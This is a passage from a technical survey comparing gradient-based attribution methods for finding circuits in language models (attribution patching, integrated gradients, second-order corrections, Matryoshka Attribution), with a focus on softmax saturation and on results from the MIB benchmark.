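Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, make the same simplification for a different purpose. They draw *attribution graphs*, which show how features in a language model lead to its output on one prompt. They replace the feedforward blocks with a trained substitute built from more interpretable features, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt. The direct connection between any two features is then linear, so gradient times input measures it exactly within the substitute model.

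The drawback is that no connection in the graph runs through a query or a key. In the example with "Mary" and "John", the graph could show a head copying "Mary" to the last position, but not the features that made the head attend to "Mary". This omission is at least explicit. An ordinary gradient also loses the pathway when the head is saturated, but it returns a small number that can be mistaken for a measurement of the pathway's effect.

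Kamath and colleagues later filled part of the gap by explaining the attention patterns themselves through interactions between features. Interactions are a natural unit here. If a query and a key are each a sum of feature contributions, their dot product is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each side:

$$q\cdot k=\Big(\sum_a q_a\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_b k_b\Big)=\sum_{a,b}q_a\cdot k_b.$$

This sum contains no softmax, so nothing in it saturates, but it also omits the comparison with competing scores that Franco and colleagues include in ACC++.

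### Adding the curvature

If the gradient misleads because the function bends, measuring the bend is an obvious next step. Zhang and Wang add the second term of the Taylor expansion to the attribution patching estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_2=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

The *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measured quantity $M$ with respect to the patched activation. The full matrix would be enormous for a large activation, but the formula uses only the product $H\delta$. The software computes the gradient while keeping a record of the calculation, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result again. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching alone.

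The two terms also give a *reliability score*, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}.$$

A score near 0 suggests the gradient estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 means the neglected curvature may be as large as the estimate. For long patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into equal steps and recompute both terms at the start of each.

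On the two-position example, a single step barely helps, because the second derivative has vanished along with the first. Smaller steps do better once they reach the steep part of the curve:

| Steps | Backward passes | Estimate (true effect −0.49995) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1 | −0.00045 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.0027 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.116 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.451 |
| 10 | 20 | −0.495 |

On the same path, integrated gradients with five midpoints gave 0.499 in five backward passes. Curvature is most useful where the function bends gently, but here the first few steps use it on a plateau.

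The reliability score for this patch is 5, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use in many of their tests. The score correctly flags the estimate, but it implies an error about five times the size of the estimate, while the actual error is about 1,100 times the estimate. On a saturated plateau, the first and second derivatives are almost equal in size, so the reliability score is about half the length of the patch. A patch that raises the first score from 10 to 20 therefore also has a reliability score of 5, although it changes the output by only 0.000045. The one-step correction for that patch has the wrong sign, predicting a drop of 0.0018. When a component in a saturated region is flagged, running a real patch is better than applying a one-step correction.

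Their error bound has a similar weakness. They estimate how fast the curvature changes by measuring it only at the start, middle and end of the path. In the two-position example, these points are scores of 10, 5 and 0, which miss the strongest bend, near 1.3. The bound on the remaining error is therefore 0.22, but the actual error is 0.497. In their own check, the bound held for 82% of the measurements in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

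The method usually worked much better on trained models. One step reduced the median error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before their activation function. The main exception was indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, where one step raised the error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, and five steps brought it down to 18%. On Pythia-410M, a reliability threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

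Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 is a previous-token head, which copies information about each token to the next position. Later heads can use that information to recognise a repeated name. Activation patching measured the head's effect as 0.765, making it the seventh most important head, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Saturation in a later head could easily have caused the underestimate, but the experiment did not establish whether it did.

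### What the downstream-error finding covers

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in attribution patching arises in the network after the patched component, so corrections based on local curvature must fall short. They compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function, $f''(z)$, with the curvature of the whole route from that neuron's input to the output. The route's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with $f''(z)$ gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

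This comparison covers neurons in feedforward blocks. Elsewhere in the paper they patch attention heads, but only at the heads' outputs, after the softmax, and never patch a query, key or attention score. The correlation of 0.04 therefore does not show that the softmax that a query feeds into is a minor source of error. In the two-position head, it is the only source.

Even for neurons, the conclusion goes further than the evidence. By the chain rule,

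$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2}=\frac{dM}{df}\,f''(z)+\frac{d^2M}{df^2}\,f'(z)^2.$$

The local part of the curvature is $f''(z)$ multiplied by $dM/df$, the neuron's influence on the output. The published formula omits $dM/df$, so its correction has the wrong scale. Since neurons differ greatly in their influence, a weak correlation is also unsurprising.

Judging by the paper's own error figures, though, most of the error for a typical neuron seems to come from the local nonlinearity. Changing a neuron's input from $z$ to $z'$ has the same effect as changing its output from $f(z)$ to $f(z')$, so the two gradient estimates differ only in whether the gradient passes through the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% when it did and 6.2% when it did not.

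The figures for attention heads are more informative about softmax-only fixes. All the error in patching a head's output arises downstream by definition, and the median error was between 4% and 8% in the four models with full results. If a patched query changes the head's output by a similar amount, recomputing the softmax exactly would remove the large error and leave one of about this size. The remaining error can still matter, because it averaged between 7% and 69% on the five most important heads, depending on the model and task. Recomputing the patched head's own softmax does not reduce it.

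Zhang and Wang also compared their second-order correction with AtP*, which includes the query-key correction. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the median error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. This is a weak test of the query-key correction because Zhang and Wang used their own implementation, which changes the backward pass through the softmax. The published version instead re-estimates only queries and keys, so it cannot change the estimate for a head's output.

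The two corrections could work together. An analyst could compute the head's new output $o'$ exactly from the patched query, and then apply the second-order formula to the change $o'-o$:

$$\hat\Delta=g\cdot(o'-o)+\tfrac12\,(o'-o)^{\top}H_o\,(o'-o),$$

where $H_o$ is the Hessian with respect to the head's output. Zhang and Wang do not test this combination. It would handle the first softmax exactly and gentle curvature after it approximately. A second saturated head further along would still defeat it.

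## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

Most of the experiments described so far used their own models, prompts and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to test such methods under the same conditions. Integrated gradients does better on it than plain attribution patching, but the scores don't show how much of the difference comes from softmax saturation.

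### The circuit-localisation track

In this track, each method ranks a model's components or connections by their importance for a task. The track covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenging version. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted version. For indirect object identification, the corrupted prompt replaces the repeated name with a third name, as in the EAP-IG experiments, so this task too may not test a move from one saturated position to another.

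The benchmark takes the top-ranked connections to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Everything outside a circuit $C$ takes its value from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is then

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component corrupted. Faithfulness can exceed 1, the full model's value, if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

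The main score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. A second score, the distance, is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. For the area score, circuits consist of the connections with the most positive attributions, and for the distance, those with the largest absolute attributions. A random ranking has an area of about 0.25, because faithfulness is near 0 at 50% of the connections and then rises to 1 at 100%.

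### Plain gradients and integrated gradients

Mueller and colleagues ran EAP-IG with five steps. These are the area scores on the public test set, with exact activation patching where they had time to run it:

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | EAP-IG | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 Small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.30 |
| | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.21 |
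| | Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | – |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | – |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.99 | – |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| | Gemma-2 2B | 1.49 | 1.64 | – |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 1.05 | – |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 1.08 | 1.53 | – |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.80 | 1.04 | – |
| ARC, challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.98 | – |

EAP-IG is ahead in every row, by a wide margin on indirect object identification and by very little on multiple choice in the two larger models. Its advantage mostly disappears on the distance score, where it does better than attribution patching in four of the eleven rows, worse in three and equally well in four.

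The two scores differ most for attribution patching in Qwen-2.5 on indirect object identification. Its area of 0.26 is no better than that of a random ranking, but its distance of 0.15 is far better than the random ranking's 0.72. Attribution patching apparently gave the important connections large attributions but got the sign of some wrong, so circuits built from the connections with the most positive attributions left those out.

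In the two-position head, saturation makes the estimate too small but doesn't change its sign. In a larger network, it could also change the sign. If a component helps the right answer through a saturated head and slightly hurts it by another route, the gradient reflects only the harmful effect. Saturation could therefore explain the wrong signs, but so could any other strong curvature.

### What the scores can reveal about saturation

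Exact patching has no gradient error, but it did not always score highest. It was best in GPT-2, but EAP-IG beat it on both Qwen tasks, and on multiple choice it tied with plain attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was slow. They also note that it measures each connection separately, while the benchmark removes many at once. A method can therefore score higher on this benchmark without estimating individual effects more accurately, and removing saturation error does not necessarily raise its score.

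They also trained a small transformer to implement a known circuit for indirect object identification. The score here is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Attribution patching scored 0.73 and EAP-IG 0.71, so EAP-IG's large advantage on the same task in ordinary models did not carry over. A version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations scored 0.81, and exact patching scored only 0.28.

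How a method selects connections also affects its score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark's hidden test set. One team kept EAP-IG's attributions but changed how it built circuits from them, in part by discarding connections whose sign flipped when it resampled the training prompts. On indirect object identification, this raised the area score in Llama-3.1 from 2.04 to 2.39 and left the other three models almost unchanged. Another team averaged attribution patching, two versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask, and scored 2.43 in GPT-2, compared with 1.89 for EAP-IG. Neither team changed how gradients pass through the softmax.

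### Matryoshka Attribution: learning the ranking

A *learned mask* gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 that blends its value on the original prompt with its value on the corrupted prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the model keeps its answer with as few intact components as possible. Most of these methods use a penalty to control how many components stay intact, and the user has to tune the penalty's strength and train a separate mask for each circuit size.

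Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, replaces the penalty with a random budget. Each of the $N$ components starts with a ranking score $s_i=0$. Every training step then does the following:

1. Draw a pair of prompts and a budget $k$ between 1 and $N-1$.
2. Set each weight to $\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c)$, choosing the shift $c$ so that the weights sum to $k$.
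3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by $\alpha_i$ times the value it computes plus $1-\alpha_i$ times its corrupted value.
4. Update the ranking scores in the direction that increases the logit difference.

Raising the budget raises every weight, so each circuit contains the circuits for smaller budgets. The sigmoid in the mask can saturate too. A component far from the cut-off has a weight near 0 or 1 and receives almost no gradient in that step. The random budget keeps moving the cut-off, so the same component can still be on the steep part of the sigmoid in other steps.

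### The link to integrated gradients

At the start of training all ranking scores are equal, so every weight is $t=k/N$ and has the slope $t(1-t)$. If $M$ is the logit difference, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_i}=t(1-t)\Big[G_i(t)-\frac1N\sum_j G_j(t)\Big].$$

Here $G_i(t)$ is gradient times input for component $i$, computed with every component blended to the same degree $t$. The first training gradient is therefore gradient times input minus its average over all components, multiplied by a common factor. Averaging over random budgets turns this into an integral:

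$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_i}\right]\approx\frac16\Big[I_i-\frac1N\sum_j I_j\Big],\qquad I_i=\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,G_i(t)\,dt.$$

$I_i$ is integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, so one training step approximates, in expectation, a centred version of integrated gradients. The approximation improves as the number of components grows. It applies to plain gradient descent, but with Adam, the optimiser used for the main results, the first step can depend almost entirely on the gradient's sign.

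Suppose a model with many components has one that sets the first score in the two-position head and another that adds 0.1 directly to the output. Attribution patching assigns them 0.00045 and 0.1, which ranks them in the wrong order. Their $I_i$ values, about 0.32 and 0.10, rank them correctly, although the first is still below the true effect of 0.49995. Matryoshka Attribution uses only the ranking, so it is neither complete nor linear, and the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods does not apply to it.

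### Results against tuned baselines

On the official leaderboard, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It took 5,000 training steps per task to rank the connections, each with one backward pass, while EAP-IG took 500 to 5,000 backward passes. The two methods therefore use similar amounts of compute for a whole task. But Matryoshka Attribution produces one ranking for the task, whereas attribution patching can explain a single pair of prompts with one backward pass.

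Arora and colleagues also tuned and reran the gradient methods with whole attention heads and feedforward blocks as the components. These are average area scores on the validation set:

| Method | Backward passes per prompt pair | Area score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 |
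| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1.31 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution without learning | 1 | 1.33 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1 | 2.06 |

On the test set, Matryoshka Attribution beat every gradient baseline on all twelve combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately. Without learning, it did about as well as integrated gradients, as the derivation suggests. Training the mask accounts for the rest of its lead.

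Five steps of integrated gradients, the usual number in circuit studies, were too few here. In Qwen-2.5 on indirect object identification, going from five steps to ten raised the score from 0.25 to 1.37. For connections, the same change raised the average only from 1.56 to 1.61. *Expected gradients* takes one gradient at a random point on the path for each pair of prompts and averages over prompts to approximate the integral. It matched ten-step integrated gradients with a tenth of the computation, so it is the better choice for ranking components over a dataset.

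Some of these comparisons suggest that the softmax derivative was not the main problem in these tests. AttnLRP scored almost three times as high as gradient times input without changing that derivative. To counteract vanishing gradients, GIM calculates the derivative as if all attention scores were half as large, but it did no better than AttnLRP. This evidence is limited because the two methods also differ in other rules.

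The gradient through queries and keys also carried some useful information. RelP normally blocks this gradient by freezing the attention weights. Restoring it raised RelP's score on indirect object identification in GPT-2 from 0.25 to 1.41, which would be unlikely if all the relevant heads were saturated. In Llama-3.1, however, the same change lowered the score from 1.11 to 0.41.

AtP\*, which includes the query-key correction, differed from plain attribution patching by at most 0.03 on the eight combinations where both have results. This is again a weak test of the correction, because the components were whole heads and feedforward blocks.

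### Problems with the area score

Arora and colleagues criticise the score on which their own method leads. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at one circuit size can hide poor faithfulness at another. In GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the circuits built from their ranking of connections scored 10.59 on the validation set. This means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer more than ten times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits describe the model poorly, even though they are good at producing the answer.

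The score also gives little weight to small circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections, and less than a hundredth comes from circuits with under 1%. Matryoshka Attribution trains on the logit difference with all budgets equally likely, which is close to what the area score measures. This similarity probably explains part of its lead.

Arora and colleagues propose an alternative, *compactness*, which measures how often a circuit still prefers the right answer to the corrupted prompt's answer and gives equal weight to each doubling of circuit size. For connections, EAP-IG averages 0.93 on the validation set and Matryoshka Attribution 0.83, so their order reverses. Drawing small budgets more often and training with plain gradient descent raise Matryoshka Attribution to 0.94 but lower its area score from 6.59 to 5.89.

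### Are the circuits consistent and specific?

A circuit can score well and still reveal little about how a model performs a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests, across six tasks and five models, whether different prompts for the same task lead to the same circuit, and whether removing that circuit harms performance on its own task more than on others. The study defines a task's circuit as the components that rank in the top 10% for at least half of the task's prompts.

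With heads and feedforward blocks as components, EAP-IG's circuits were consistent but not specific. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for each prompt, but removing it lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. With individual neurons as components, coverage fell to 3.9% and the difference in accuracy rose to 29.4 points.

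RelP showed the same pattern but selected different components. For the same task, the RelP and EAP-IG circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in EAP-IG's circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were feedforward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. Components like these may be necessary for almost everything the model does.

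*Beyond Patching* builds consistency into its method by averaging the gradients of the loss over paraphrases of each prompt. It then finds the directions that these gradients share across prompts and ranks components by how much they contribute to those directions. The method needs no corrupted prompts, and it performed about as well as or better than attribution patching and EAP-IG on twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M.

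However, it examines only each attention head's value and output weights, so it cannot identify an important query or key. Including the query weights would not fix this in a saturated head, because the query's gradient there can be close to zero on every paraphrase.

### Choosing between the methods

The table below shows whether each method detects the importance of a query or key in a saturated head, and whether it detects the importance of *duplicated positions*. These positions hold the same information, like the twins with scores of 10 and 10, and their importance appears only when both scores change. Compute figures are for one pair of prompts unless otherwise noted.

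| Method | Saturated query or key? | Duplicated positions? | Cost | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Yes | Only if the patch affects all copies | One forward pass per component | Corrupted prompt, target |
| Attribution patching | No | No | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components | Corrupted prompt, target |
| Query-key correction | Yes, for the patched query or key, but not for components upstream | Only if the patch affects all copies | Less than two extra forward passes | Corrupted prompt, target |
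| Integrated gradients, including EAP-IG | Yes, if the path crosses the steep region and the steps sample it | Yes, if all copies change along the path | One forward and one backward pass per step | Baseline, path, number and placement of steps |
| ACC++ | Yes, for its effect on an attention weight | Yes, because it explains attention and ignores the values | One forward pass, then calculations on the scores | Head, position, stopping threshold |
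| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes, if all copies change between the runs | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Reference input, rules, how to break up the softmax |
| CP-LRP and RelP | No, they freeze the attention weights | No | One backward pass, plus a run on the corrupted prompt for RelP | Target, propagation rules |
| AttnLRP | No, it keeps the vanished derivative | No | One backward pass | Target, propagation rules |
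| GIM | Partly, because shrinking the scores enlarges the derivative | Partly, if shrinking the scores gives other positions more weight | One backward pass | How much to shrink the scores, other backward rules |
| Second-order correction | Only with enough steps to reach the steep region | Only if the patch affects all copies and the steps reach the steep region | About 2.8 times attribution patching for one step | Number of steps, reliability threshold |
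| Matryoshka Attribution | Yes, if blending moves the head off the plateau | Yes, when all copies fade together | 500 to 5,000 training steps per task | Prompt pairs, loss, budget distribution, optimiser settings |
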